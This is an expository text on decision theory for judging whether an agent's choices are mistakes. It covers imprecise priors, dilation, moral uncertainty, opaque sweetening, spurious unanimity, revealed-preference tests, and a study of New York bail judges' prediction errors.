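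Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, study a standard that permits exactly the options that are best for some pair in the set. Evaluators who adopt it must reject the city hotel. But their verdict fails the test of convincing the agent that something else was better, because they can't name an alternative, even a coin toss, that is better for every pair. In the bread case, they could at least describe the mixture that the agent should have preferred.

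Some verdicts hold even when both beliefs and values vary. Pease and Whitmeyer (2025), in *How to Make an Action Better*, ask which changes to an act are sure to keep it preferred to a rival, whatever the chooser believes and however risk-averse they are. Suppose the agent knows only that its client prefers an umbrella stall to an ice-cream stall. The client must then also prefer a stall with half of each, which would earn £7 in rain and £4 otherwise, to ice cream alone. This client prefers a coin toss between umbrellas and ice cream to ice cream alone, and a risk-averse person likes the half-and-half stall at least as much as the toss, because it pays the average of the toss's two results in each kind of weather.

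Pease and Whitmeyer prove that, for risk-averse or risk-neutral clients, essentially the only guaranteed replacements are acts that do at least as well in every state as some such blend. If the client may also like risk, the replacement has to dominate either umbrellas or ice cream state by state, and the half-and-half stall dominates neither. So one reported preference and the assumption that the client doesn't like risk are enough to fault an agent that sells ice cream when it could have sold both.

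### How data narrow the set

The usual way to update a set of priors is to apply Bayes' rule to each one separately. Suppose the evaluators can't agree on which product to sell, and they consult a barometer that predicts rain with probability 0.8 if rain is coming and 0.2 if it isn't. A prediction of rain multiplies the odds of rain by 4, so the range from 0.3 to 0.6 becomes roughly 0.63 to 0.86. Umbrellas then have an expected profit of at least £7.58 and no other product has more than £5, so selling anything else is an error. If the barometer predicts dry weather, the range becomes about 0.10 to 0.27, and ice cream is the only defensible choice.

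Data don't always help this much. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, study models in which part of the prior never changes, however much data arrive. For example, if a school records how often bad weather closed its fair early but not whether the cause was rain or wind, more of these records will never reveal the share due to rain.

Surprising data can widen the range of probabilities. Pericchi notes that this happens with sets of priors built around a base prior when the data conflict with it. Suppose the base prior has weight 0.9 and gives each day a 0.4 probability of rain, independently of other days. The remaining 0.1 of the weight may go to any other daily probability. The chance of rain tomorrow then lies between 0.36 and 0.46. If two of the next five days are rainy, the range shrinks to about 0.39 to 0.41. If all five are rainy, it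 grows to about 0.40 to 0.95. The top of the range comes from putting the spare weight on constant rain, which five rainy days make much more probable. If the spare weight was on constant drought, the rain rules that out and leaves only the base prior's 0.4.

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, examine such ranges. They also examine a method that avoids them by keeping only the prior that makes the observed data most probable. After five rainy days, that would leave the figure of 0.95. The method is useful for forecasting, but a verdict based on it no longer holds for everyone whose prior was in the set.

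*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) describes a more general conflict between learning and robustness. An analyst who tightly restricts how probable each prior can make the observed data gets stable conclusions but cannot learn from the data. Relaxing the restriction makes learning possible, but also makes the conclusions more sensitive to the choice of prior.

### Dilation

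The range can even widen whatever the new information turns out to be, which is called *dilation*. Suppose that on the day of the fair the agent still doesn't know whether it is raining there, with p between 0.3 and 0.6. An organiser there tosses a fair coin out of the agent's sight and offers the agent either £4.50 or a ticket that pays £10 if the coin landed heads. The ticket is worth £5 under every prior, so taking the £4.50 would be an error.

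Before the agent decides, the organiser truthfully says either "heads and raining, or tails and dry" or "heads and dry, or tails and raining". After the first message, the probability of heads equals p, the probability of rain, which lies between 0.3 and 0.6, so the ticket is worth £3 to £6. After the second, the probability of heads is 1 − p, which lies between 0.4 and 0.7, so the ticket is worth £4 to £7. Both ranges include £4.50, so whichever message arrives, taking the £4.50 can no longer be judged an error.

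Under each individual prior, the probability of heads still averages 0.5 across the two messages. With p = 0.3, for example, it becomes 0.3 after one message and 0.7 after the other, and the messages are equally likely. The range widens because people agree about the coin but not about the weather, and after either message, the probability they give to heads depends on the probability they give to the weather.

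An agent following Γ-maximin takes the certain £4.50 after either message, because the ticket's lowest value is £3 or £4, depending on the message. Yet always taking the ticket is worth £5 under every prior. Giacomini and colleagues distinguish choosing a whole plan by its worst case before the data arrive from choosing an act by its worst case afterwards. The two methods can disagree, and only the first is guaranteed, under some technical conditions, not to choose a dominated plan.

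An evaluator who sees only the agent's response to one message can't prove that the agent made an error. If the evaluator reruns the agent with the other message and the agent takes the £4.50 both times, the two responses together form a dominated plan.

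## Agreement among moral theories and among people

Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto, and she expects to enjoy them equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, which would make neither dish the better choice. But she also finds it plausible that animal welfare matters, which would make the risotto better. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use this case to argue that Jane would make a mistake by choosing the foie gras, whether or not eating it is actually wrong.

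### Dominance without a common scale

Suppose someone has some credence, or degree of belief, in each of several moral theories. Under the dominance principle, that person should choose A over B if every one of those theories ranks A at least as high as B and at least one ranks A higher. An AI agent that knew Jane's views and ordered her the foie gras would violate the principle on her behalf.

The principle uses only the order in which each theory ranks the options. To see why sizes don't matter, let c₁ and c₂ be Jane's credences in two theories, and let v₁ and v₂ be the numbers those theories give to options. Comparing the theories requires conversion rates k₁ and k₂, both positive, that put them on one scale. The expected lead of A over B is then

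c₁k₁[v₁(A) − v₁(B)] + c₂k₂[v₂(A) − v₂(B)].

If A dominates B, neither term is negative and at least one is positive, so A is better whatever the conversion rates are. Someone who thinks no such rates exist can also accept this conclusion. The principle even applies to theories that only classify acts as permitted or forbidden.

This is a real advantage, because nobody has found an uncontroversial way to set the rates. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, explains why even two theories that agree on a ranking may not share a scale. Take these invented values for five actions:

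| Action | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

Under both theories, the step from A to B is as large as the step from B to C, and the step from C to D is as large as the step from D to E. If we assume the step from A to B matters equally under both theories, we have to multiply Theory 1's numbers by 4, which makes the step from C to D worth 16 under Theory 1 and 1 under Theory 2. If we instead assume the step from C to D matters equally, the step from A to B is worth 0.25 under Theory 1 and 4 under Theory 2. Sepielli once proposed using shared rankings to set the scale, but credits Toby Ord and Brian Hedden with pointing out that this doesn't work.

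Some philosophers reject the whole approach because they think that what Jane ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, not on which theories she believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Podgorski replies that when a person's moral and factual beliefs depend on each other, a rule that ignores the moral beliefs sometimes recommends an act the person is certain is morally worse than an alternative.

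The objection has less force when the theories belong to different people evaluating an agent together. Those evaluators may have no doubts, and each can approve of the risotto, or at least not mind it, on the theory they already hold.

### Testing rules for moral uncertainty

One simple rule is to follow the most probable theory. If Jane is 60% confident that animal welfare has no value, this rule permits either dish, so it violates the dominance principle. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman fixed the rule by breaking ties with the second most probable theory, then the third, and so on.

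A harder problem for the rule is how to count theories. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Tracy can produce a larger total benefit that she must share out unequally, or a slightly smaller one that she can share out equally. She gives 2% credence to utilitarianism, which favours the larger total, and 98% to the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, though she is unsure how much more. If we count that view as 98 separate theories with 1% each, utilitarianism is her most probable theory, and under the rule she must follow it even though she is 98% confident that it gives the wrong answer. Gustafsson has since abandoned the rule for another reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who follows it can end up taking a series of actions that is worse in expectation than an available alternative under every theory they take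 seriously.

Tracy could instead choose whichever option is most likely to be right, which solves her problem but creates another. Suppose three equally probable theories rank three options, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. X then has a two-thirds chance of being better than Y, Y has the same chance of being better than Z, and Z has the same chance of being better than X. Someone who follows this rule and starts with Y would pay to swap it for X, pay again to swap X for Z, and pay a third time to swap Z for Y. They end up with Y again and less money, which is worse under all three theories if each gives money some value.

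MacAskill and colleagues defend a third rule, maximising *expected choiceworthiness*. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory, and the rule averages it across theories, weighted by credence in each. As the formula above shows, the rule respects dominance when all the values are finite and the theories share a scale. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* shows that it can violate dominance when values are infinite. Suppose breaking an absolute moral rule has a value of minus infinity. An act that might break it then has the same expected value as an act that is certain to break it. Maximising expected choiceworthiness therefore doesn't favour the first act, even though that act is better if it turns out not to break the moral rule and no worse if it does.

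The dominance principle says less than it may seem to about options that every theory condemns. MacAskill and colleagues describe a doctor, Susan, who is unsure whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters morally. She has three options, to which we can give these values:

| Option | Chimpanzee's welfare doesn't matter | Chimpanzee's welfare matters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −100 |
| B | −5 | −5 |
| C | −100 | 0 |

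Susan knows that B is wrong, because A is better if the chimpanzee's welfare doesn't matter and C is better if it does. Yet MacAskill and colleagues recommend B, because A and C both risk something far worse. B also isn't dominated, because neither A nor C is better under both theories, and a coin toss between them averages −50. The city hotel that scored 6 for both Ana and Ben is similar, since it was neither person's favourite but no alternative was better for both.

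### When theories disagree about risk

*Against Moral Hedging* (Nissan-Rozen, 2015) gives a counterexample to maximising expected moral value and to a wider family of rules. Another invented example shows that hedging between moral theories in this way can conflict with dominance if the theories disagree about how to treat risk.

A council can build a library, or toss a coin and build a park on heads or a museum on tails. Its adviser gives equal credence to two theories that share a scale:

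| Result | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Museum | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Library | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

However the coin lands, the adviser will rank the result above the library, by 5 to 4.8. Before the toss, though, the adviser has to average the gamble's value under each theory. Under Theory 1, which ignores risk, the gamble is worth 5. Under Theory 2, which is risk-averse, the probability of the better result is squared, so a one-half chance of 10 is worth only 2.5. The average is 3.75, so the adviser chooses the library, despite knowing that they would rank either result of the toss higher. This couldn't happen if both theories used ordinary expected values, because the gamble would then be worth 5 under each.

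Nissan-Rozen blames the assumption that we can compare moral value across theories. MacAskill and colleagues reply that someone who is unsure how much risk morality allows has no reason to accept the form of dominance that hedging violates. Their reply is reasonable here because under Theory 2 the gamble itself is objectionable, and comparing the results one at a time leaves that out.

Dominance across coin tosses also differs from dominance across theories. Theory 1 favours the gamble and Theory 2 favours the library, so the principle that ruled out foie gras for Jane doesn't rule out either option here.

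### A threshold for risking a broken promise

*Deontological* theories contain rules that people must not break even to bring about better results. They seem to need a threshold for how much risk of breaking a rule is acceptable, but any particular number looks arbitrary. Tarsney derives a threshold from stochastic dominance.

Suppose you have tickets to a big game this afternoon, but you may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house, and you can't contact her. Keeping a promise ranks above anything a pleasant afternoon could offer, and breaking one ranks below anything an unpleasant afternoon could involve. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5.

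| Choice | Promised (probability p) | Didn't promise (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Paint | best | 5 |
| Go to the game | worst | 20 |

Painting is worth at least 5 whether or not you made a promise, while the game is worth that much only if you didn't. The chance of getting at least 20 is p if you paint and 1 − p if you go to the game. Painting therefore stochastically dominates the game when p is at least 0.5. At p = 0.49 it doesn't, because the game has a 0.51 chance of being worth 20 and painting has only a 0.49 chance of being worth that much.

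The threshold falls if you might not enjoy the game. Suppose your team has a one-in-three chance of losing, in which case the game is worth −10. The chance that the game is worth at least 20 is now (2/3)(1 − p), and painting dominates when

p ≥ (2/3)(1 − p),

which means when p is at least 0.4.

The same reasoning works if you know what you said but not whether it was binding, perhaps because you agreed to help while on strong painkillers after an operation. You then have to rank a kept promise, under the view that it was binding, against a good afternoon, under the view that it wasn't. Jane's case required no such ranking across theories, but you still don't need to know how much better one result is than another.

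The result depends heavily on the special value of keeping a promise. If helping Petunia were worth 5 whether or not you had promised, painting could never be worth 20, and it would dominate only if you were certain of the promise. That is a large assumption for some rules. Applied to the rule against killing, it means that refraining from killing someone outranks every ordinary good. (Tarsney notes that with enough background uncertainty, it's sufficient to assume either that keeping the rule is especially good or that breaking it is especially bad.)

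Tarsney also concedes that the threshold is too lenient for serious rules. A judge shouldn't feel free to punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. The argument shows only that exceeding the threshold is a mistake, so stricter principles could still rule out acts that fall below it.

Thresholds can also give contradictory verdicts when choices are combined. In a case from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, two skiers are each about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each of them only by shooting. You must shoot a deliberate killer but must never shoot an innocent person. If each skier independently has a 0.4 chance of being innocent, a threshold of 0.5 requires you to shoot each one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, so the same threshold forbids shooting both.

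Tarsney answers by assessing each shot separately. This implies, awkwardly, that you may kill both skiers with a single bullet if you could also have shot them one at a time, but not if the single bullet was your only option. Tarsney accepts this drawback.

### A pound in one of two boxes

*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes preferences that are "insensitive to mild sweetening". The client who couldn't rank the mountain and beach weekends, even with £5 added to one of them, had such preferences. The choice between vouchers for those weekends was an example of Hare's *opaque sweetening* puzzle, which challenges the idea that agreement among utility functions always shows that a choice is a mistake.

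Suppose a client can't rank a watch against a painting. A fair coin decides which item goes in which of two closed boxes, and someone adds £1 to the right-hand box. The client's agent must choose a box. Let the painting be worth £500 and the watch w, where any value of w from £400 to £600 is admissible.

| Box | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | w | 500 | (w + 500)/2 |
| Right | 500 + 1 | w + 1 | (w + 500)/2 + 1 |

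The right box is ahead by £1 for every w. But its lead is 501 − w if the coin landed heads and w − 499 if it landed tails, and either amount could be anything from −£99 to £101. So the client knows that if both boxes were open, they wouldn't prefer the contents of the right one.

If each value of w belongs to a different person, taking the left box is plainly worse, because each person definitely prefers the right box before it is opened. The puzzle arises when the set describes one client who has no settled value for the watch. That client may ask why they must prefer something now that they won't prefer once they know everything.

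Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) argues that the client should use stochastic dominance anyway. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) agree, and deny that people should always adopt the attitudes they will have later. For example, before a coin toss you should be indifferent between a ticket that pays £1 on heads and one that pays £1 on tails, even though you know you won't be indifferent after the toss.

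They also ask what the client could be giving up by taking the sweetened option. In their example, someone can't rank a career as a lawyer, which pays better, against a career as a poet, which is more fulfilling. One gamble gives law on heads and poetry on tails. The other reverses these and adds $1 of salary either way. The two gambles offer the same prospects of fulfilment, and the second offers slightly more money, so nothing the person cares about favours the first.

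Their more formal argument starts with outcomes that anyone can rank. If one prize is an apple and the other is poison, you shouldn't care which side of a fair coin brings which. The same goes for an orange and poison. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple | orange | poison |
| 2 | poison | orange | apple |
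| 3 | orange | poison | apple |
| 4 | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble differs from the one before it only by swapping poison with a fruit, so you should be indifferent between them all. Gambles 1 and 4 differ only by swapping the apple and the orange, so you shouldn't care which side of the coin brings which fruit, even if you can't rank apples against oranges. By the same reasoning, the client shouldn't care which box has the watch and which has the painting, so the extra pound decides the choice.

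The argument assumes that indifference is transitive and that we may ignore states in which two gambles give the same result. A critic can reject either assumption. But *Hard Choices Made Harder* shows that no decision theory for people with such preferences can satisfy a handful of independently plausible constraints. Any theory must therefore violate at least one of them, and requiring the client to take the extra pound seems a small concession.

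The difference in expected value can be larger than a pound. Francis and Gustafsson compare a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday against an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so anyone who assigns a fixed positive value to each dollar and each day off prefers the first job. If the admissible values of a day off run from $1,000 to $4,000, the first job is worth $15,000 to $30,000 more than the gamble in expectation. But it is better than each of the gamble's two possible outcomes at some values in that range and worse at others.

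### Agreement based on conflicting beliefs

The *Pareto principle* ranks A above B whenever everyone prefers A. It is less convincing when people agree for incompatible reasons. Two men want to fight a duel. Each gives winning a utility of 10, losing −60 and not fighting 0, and each thinks he has a 0.9 chance of winning. For each of them, the duel has an expected utility of

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3.

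Both men prefer to fight, so an assistant that follows the Pareto principle would help arrange the duel. But they can't both be right about their chances. If p is the probability that the first man wins, he should want the duel only if p is above 6/7, and his opponent should want it only if p is below 1/7.

The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a political example. Some voters want a constitutional amendment and others oppose it, and both groups believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side. Everyone therefore supports deciding the matter by a two-thirds majority.

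Experts can also agree spuriously, recommending the same action because of conflicting beliefs. In an example from *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024), a project gains 1 in either of two good states and loses 2 in a bad state. One expert gives the first good state a probability of 0.7, another gives the second good state 0.7, and both give the bad state 0.3. Each calculates an expected gain of 0.1 and recommends the project. A decision-maker who sees how badly they disagree about the good states may doubt their expertise and raise the probability of the bad state to 0.4. The project then has an expected loss of 0.2, so it can be sensible to reject their unanimous advice.

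Economists have proposed several ways to restrict the Pareto principle. One is to count unanimity only when people agree on the probabilities that matter for the choice. That excludes the duel, but not every misleading agreement. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses a kind that remains, which Mongin and Marcus Pivato call *complementary ignorance*. Suppose three horses are in a race. Ana has learned that horse 1 can't win, Ben has learned that horse 2 can't, and each thinks the other two horses are equally likely to win. One bet pays £1 if horse 3 wins, and another pays £1.10 if it doesn't. Ana and Ben both give horse 3 a probability of 1/2, so they agree on the relevant probabilities and prefer the second bet. But if they pooled what they know, they would realise that horse 3 must win.

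A second proposal, *no-betting Pareto*, comes from Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler. It requires that everyone prefer a change given their own beliefs, and also that some single probability assignment would make the change better for all of them. No one has to hold that assignment. The duel fails the second requirement because no value of p is both above 6/7 and below 1/7.

*Belief-neutral* welfare criteria judge an option under every probability in a shared range, such as the range between the two men's beliefs. If the evaluators add the men's utilities, the duel totals −50 whatever p is, since one man wins and the other loses. If p is between 0.1 and 0.9, the best expected result for either man is 3, and his opponent's is then −53. So even with unequal weights, the duel is a mistake under every such p unless one man counts more than about 17 times as much as the other.

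Evaluators who already use sets of utility functions and priors can avoid the problem in a similar way. If they pair each man's utilities only with his own beliefs, the duel is the better option under both pairs. If they also pair each man's utilities with his opponent's beliefs, the duel has an expected utility of −53 under each new pair, so the unanimity disappears.

Even when people share a set of priors, their unanimity can mislead if they judge by different priors from that set. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) illustrates this with two politicians. Suppose a survey will decide which of their towns gets a new road, which is worth 10 to the politician whose town gets it and nothing to the other. They could instead approve small repairs worth 3 to each. Both consider any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 that the road goes to the first town plausible. If each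 judges by the worst case, each values the road at 2 and prefers the repairs. But the first politician is using a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.8, and the road is certain to provide 10 in total, compared with 6 for the repairs. The paper proposes counting unanimity only when people also have the same tastes.

The full Pareto principle causes another problem when beliefs differ. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts earlier proofs that a group which maximises expected utility and respects every unanimous preference must follow a single member and ignore the rest. The same problem arose in the example of Ana and Ben's holiday when both beliefs and values varied. The paper finds a similar impossibility for a wide class of incomplete preferences, so leaving some options unranked doesn't automatically remove the conflict.

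### The veto of an eccentric theory

Suppose Jane gives 0.1% credence to a theory on which declining the foie gras gravely insults the cook. The risotto then no longer dominates, even though her credence in that theory is so small. A theory that ranks the dishes equally would not have this effect. Someone could invent a theory like the first for almost any choice, so a person with a little credence in every theory would get hardly any verdicts from dominance.

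If Jane ignored theories below some level of credence, say 1%, the verdict would depend on how she counts theories, as it did for Tracy. If Tracy splits each of her 98 theories into two versions with 0.5% each, the cutoff removes all of them and leaves only utilitarianism, which has 2%.

A cutoff can also violate dominance. If Jane's only reason to avoid foie gras came from a theory with 0.5% credence, ignoring that theory would leave the dishes tied, even though she had no reason to prefer the foie gras. The ignored credences can also add up. Fifty unrelated theories with 0.5% credence each have a combined credence of 25% if at most one of them can be true.

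Another option is to let the eccentric theory count in proportion to its credence. Suppose Jane gives 60% to the view that animal welfare has no value, 39.9% to the view that it does and 0.1% to the theory about insults. If g is how much better the risotto is when animals matter, and L is how much worse it is when declining the foie gras is an insult, the risotto has the higher expected choiceworthiness when

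0.399g > 0.001L,

or when L is less than 399 times g. That may seem safe, but the calculation needs the common scale that dominance let Jane avoid. It can also give the eccentric theory more power than a veto. If L has no upper limit, a theory with tiny credence can force Jane to eat the foie gras, whereas under the unanimity rule it can only prevent a verdict against doing so.

The evaluators could instead exclude the theory because they find it unreasonable, as they did with the utility function that rewards an agent for whatever it was going to do anyway. This requires no cutoff or common scale. But the verdict would no longer hold for people who accept the theory, and a theory that seems eccentric may still be right. A panel that excluded unpopular views two centuries ago might well have excluded the view that animal suffering matters, and with it any objection to the foie gras. Evaluators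 can at least name the theories they excluded, so that readers who take one of them seriously know which verdicts to reconsider.

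## Finding errors in a record of choices

An agent can avoid every dominated option and still leave a record that no admissible utility function fits, as in the Monday and Tuesday train bookings. Evaluators can't check a long record by trying utility functions one at a time, because there are infinitely many. They need a condition on the choices themselves that holds exactly when at least one admissible function fits the whole record.

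### Purchases within a budget

Suppose an agent buys tea and coffee for an office and spends £10 a week.

| Week | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Tea bought | Coffee bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 packets | 4 packets |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 packets | 2 packets |

In week 1, the agent could have bought the week 2 basket for £8 and spent the other £2 on more tea. If the agent chose well for an office that always prefers more to less, the week 1 basket must be better. But in week 2 the week 1 basket would also have cost only £8, so by the same reasoning the week 2 basket must be better. No increasing utility function fits both purchases, however much the office likes tea or coffee.

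The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP) extends this check to longer records. If the agent buys basket x when basket y costs no more, the purchase implies that x is at least as good as y. If the agent also buys y when basket z costs no more, the two purchases form a chain from x to y to z. GARP requires that, in a chain of any length, the first basket did not cost less than the last basket when the agent bought the last one.

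Afriat's theorem, which Krishnamurthy applies to radar systems, states that a finite record satisfies GARP exactly when some strictly increasing utility function fits it. Both are equivalent to the existence of a number φ and a positive number λ for each week, such that for every pair of weeks s and k,

φ_s − φ_k ≤ λ_k × (cost of basket s in week k − cost of basket k in week k).

Here φ is the utility of a week's basket and λ is the value of an extra pound that week. For the office, the inequalities are φ₂ − φ₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and φ₁ − φ₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible.

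If the agent had bought 2 packets of tea and 6 of coffee in week 2, the right-hand sides would be 4λ₁ and −2λ₂. Setting φ₁ = 0, φ₂ = 3 and both λs to 1 satisfies them. The theorem then supplies a utility function for t packets of tea and c of coffee,

U(t, c) = the smaller of t + 2c − 10 and 2t + c − 7,

under which both purchases are optimal.

A computer can run the test quickly even on long records. But passing it means little if the budget lines rarely cross. If prices never change and the agent always spends its whole budget, no record can fail.

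### Choices made with hidden information

GARP assumes that the agent knows what it is buying. When the result depends on uncertain facts, a choice that looks foolish may reflect information that the evaluators don't have.

The economists Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin found a test that allows for this, called *No Improving Action Switches*. Let P(a, ω) be the share of all occasions on which the agent took action a and the state of the world was ω. For every pair of actions a and b, the test requires

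Σ P(a, ω) u(a, ω) ≥ Σ P(a, ω) u(b, ω), summing over all states ω.

Replacing a with b every time the agent took a must not raise expected utility. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) explains that a record passes for a given utility function exactly when some private information would have made all the choices optimal.

Suppose an agent advises a client on whether to carry an umbrella. Over 100 days, the agent recommends the umbrella on 40 days, and it rains on 10 of them. The agent advises against the umbrella on the other 60 days, and it rains on 24 of them. Let c be how bad it is to carry an umbrella on a dry day, and w how bad it is to get wet. For the advice to be right, leaving the umbrella at home on all of the 40 days must be no better, so 10w ≥ 30c, and w must be at least 3c. Carrying it on all of the other 60 days must also be no better,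 so 36c ≥ 24w, and w can be at most 1.5c. No positive values of c and w satisfy both conditions.

The agent would have done better by ignoring its information and recommending the umbrella on a random 40% of days. That would have led to about 26 needless umbrellas instead of 30, and about 20 soakings instead of 24.

A chooser can pass the test while often being wrong. Caplin and colleagues reanalyse an experiment in which people saw 100 red and blue balls and guessed whether 49 or 51 were red. When the reward for a correct guess was small, people were right about 67% of the time. They passed because each of the two answers, when they gave it, was right more often than wrong.

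With the largest reward, they were right about 75% of the time. They therefore failed a stricter test, which requires that people couldn't do better in one version of the task by paying the attention they paid in another. Failing it isn't necessarily a mistake, because it can be sensible to look less carefully when little is at stake. A machine-learning system that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays also passed the test of its actions and failed the stricter one.

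### Judges who may know more than the records

Both of those tests require knowing what happened, or would have happened, after each choice. Often the choice itself makes this impossible to observe. In bail decisions, a judge predicts whether a defendant will miss their court date if released, but nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have turned up. The judge may also have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the data, and judges may differ in how they weigh wrongly releasing a defendant against wrongly detaining one.

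Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, devised a test for such cases. Suppose it costs m to release someone who then misses court and d to detain someone who would have appeared. If p is the probability of missing court, releasing has an expected cost of pm and detaining has an expected cost of (1 − p)d. The judge should therefore release defendants when p is below the threshold

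t = d/(m + d)

and detain them when it is above t.

Now take a set of defendants for whom the judge has the same threshold, and divide them into groups by their records. Every defendant the judge releases has a p of at most t. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, the share who miss court can't exceed t among the released defendants in any group. By the same reasoning, it can't be below t among the detained defendants in any group. So a threshold can exist only if

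the highest rate among released groups ≤ the lowest upper bound on the rate among detained groups.

Rambachan proves that this condition is also sufficient, so when it holds, some threshold and some private information would explain all of the judge's decisions. If it fails, the judge has misranked defendants.

The condition can detect errors only with further assumptions. If every recorded characteristic may affect utility, the judge can have a separate threshold for each kind of defendant. Any record then satisfies the condition, as long as the detained defendants of each kind could have been at least as risky as the released ones. Any record also satisfies it if the missing outcomes may take any value, because every detained defendant might have missed court and the judge might have known it.

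An exclusion restriction deals with the first problem. For example, Rambachan assumes in one version that a defendant's race and age may affect how the judge values release, but that previous missed court dates affect only the judge's predictions. This allows for a judge who discriminates by race or is lenient towards the young.

Random assignment helps with the second problem. New York City assigns judges to cases more or less at random within each court and shift, so a lenient judge's cases reveal something about the people a stricter judge detained. Suppose two judges see similar defendants from group B, who have rarely missed court before:

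| Per 100 defendants in group B | Judge being tested | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 60 | 90 |
| Released and missed court | 6 | 9 |
| Detained | 40 | 10 |

Even if all 10 people the lenient judge detained would have missed court, at most 19 in every 100 defendants would miss court if released. Of the 60 defendants the tested judge released, 6 missed court, so at most 13 of the 40 detained, or 32.5%, would have missed it.

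Suppose the tested judge also releases defendants from group A, who are of the same race and age but have often missed court, and that 40% of those released miss court again. Releasing them requires a threshold of at least 0.4, while detaining the people from group B requires one of at most 0.325, so no single threshold fits both decisions. If the judge had detained ten of the released people from group A, chosen at random, and released ten of the detained people from group B, expected missed court dates would have fallen from 4 to at most 3.25. Expected needless detentions would have fallen from at least 6.75 to 6, so the swap is an improvement however one weighs the two errors.

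### What the test found in New York

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, about 243,000 cases in total. The records divided defendants into so many kinds that each had only about four cases. He therefore trained a model on other judges' cases to predict who would miss court, and sorted defendants into ten levels of predicted risk.

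| Characteristics that may affect utility | Judges who failed | After correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

Without the correction, testing 25 judges at the 5% level could produce one or two failures by chance. The last row is surprising because letting more characteristics affect utility should make a record easier to explain. This probably happened because Rambachan rebuilt the risk levels for each set of characteristics, so the tests don't compare exactly the same groups.

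The abstract of the published article, like the 2022 version, reports the lowest corrected figure, that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes. The percentage is of the 25 busiest judges, so it represents five people. Courthouse News quotes the article as also finding that the decisions of at least 32% of judges are inconsistent with maximising expected utility. That figure matches a separate analysis in the 2022 version of whether judges released defendants without conditions or set bail, a choice that also involved predicting who could pay. For that analysis, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports corrected failure rates of 32% under three of the four assumptions about utility and 52% under the other. So 20% is the final figure for the main test, and the 32% figure doesn't conflict with it.

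The choice of outcome matters more. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted either missing court or being rearrested as misconduct, between 64% and 92% of the judges failed the test. But New York asked judges to consider only the risk of missing court, so a judge who followed that instruction perfectly could still misrank defendants by their risk of rearrest. When the test allowed judges to weigh missed court dates, non-violent crimes and violent crimes separately, the failure rates returned to between 20% and 32%.

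Among judges who failed the main test before the correction, the largest misrankings always involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest levels of predicted risk, and most involved black defendants. These judges acted as though the safest and riskiest defendants were more alike than they were. If utility can depend on race and age, one would have to set aside about 31% of the median failing judge's decisions before a threshold could explain the rest.

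Rambachan then estimated what would happen if an algorithm made some of these decisions, giving a needless detention different weights relative to a missed court date. Replacing the judges who had failed the test only at the extremes of predicted risk did at least as well as the judges at every weight he considered, and up to 20% better at some. Replacing them in all their cases did up to 25% worse at some weights. It either matched the judges or did worse when a needless detention counted 0.3 to 0.8 times as much as a missed court date. The judges' private information was apparently useful in the middle range of risk. Replacing judges who had passed the test could also make outcomes worse.

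The published abstract states that partial replacement "dominates the status quo", which is true across the range of costs. But because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, Rambachan compared the lowest plausible welfare under the algorithm with the lowest plausible welfare under the judges. This comparison is closer to Γ-maximin than to a proof that the algorithm is better whatever the missing outcomes are. New York also changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so the results may not describe its judges today.

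### What a failure means

A judge who fails the test had inaccurate beliefs, chose badly given those beliefs, or cared about something that the exclusion restriction ruled out. The test can't distinguish among these explanations. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which the data don't include. If married defendants were more likely to miss court, and a judge also thought it worse to detain them, the judge could fail without making any mistake.

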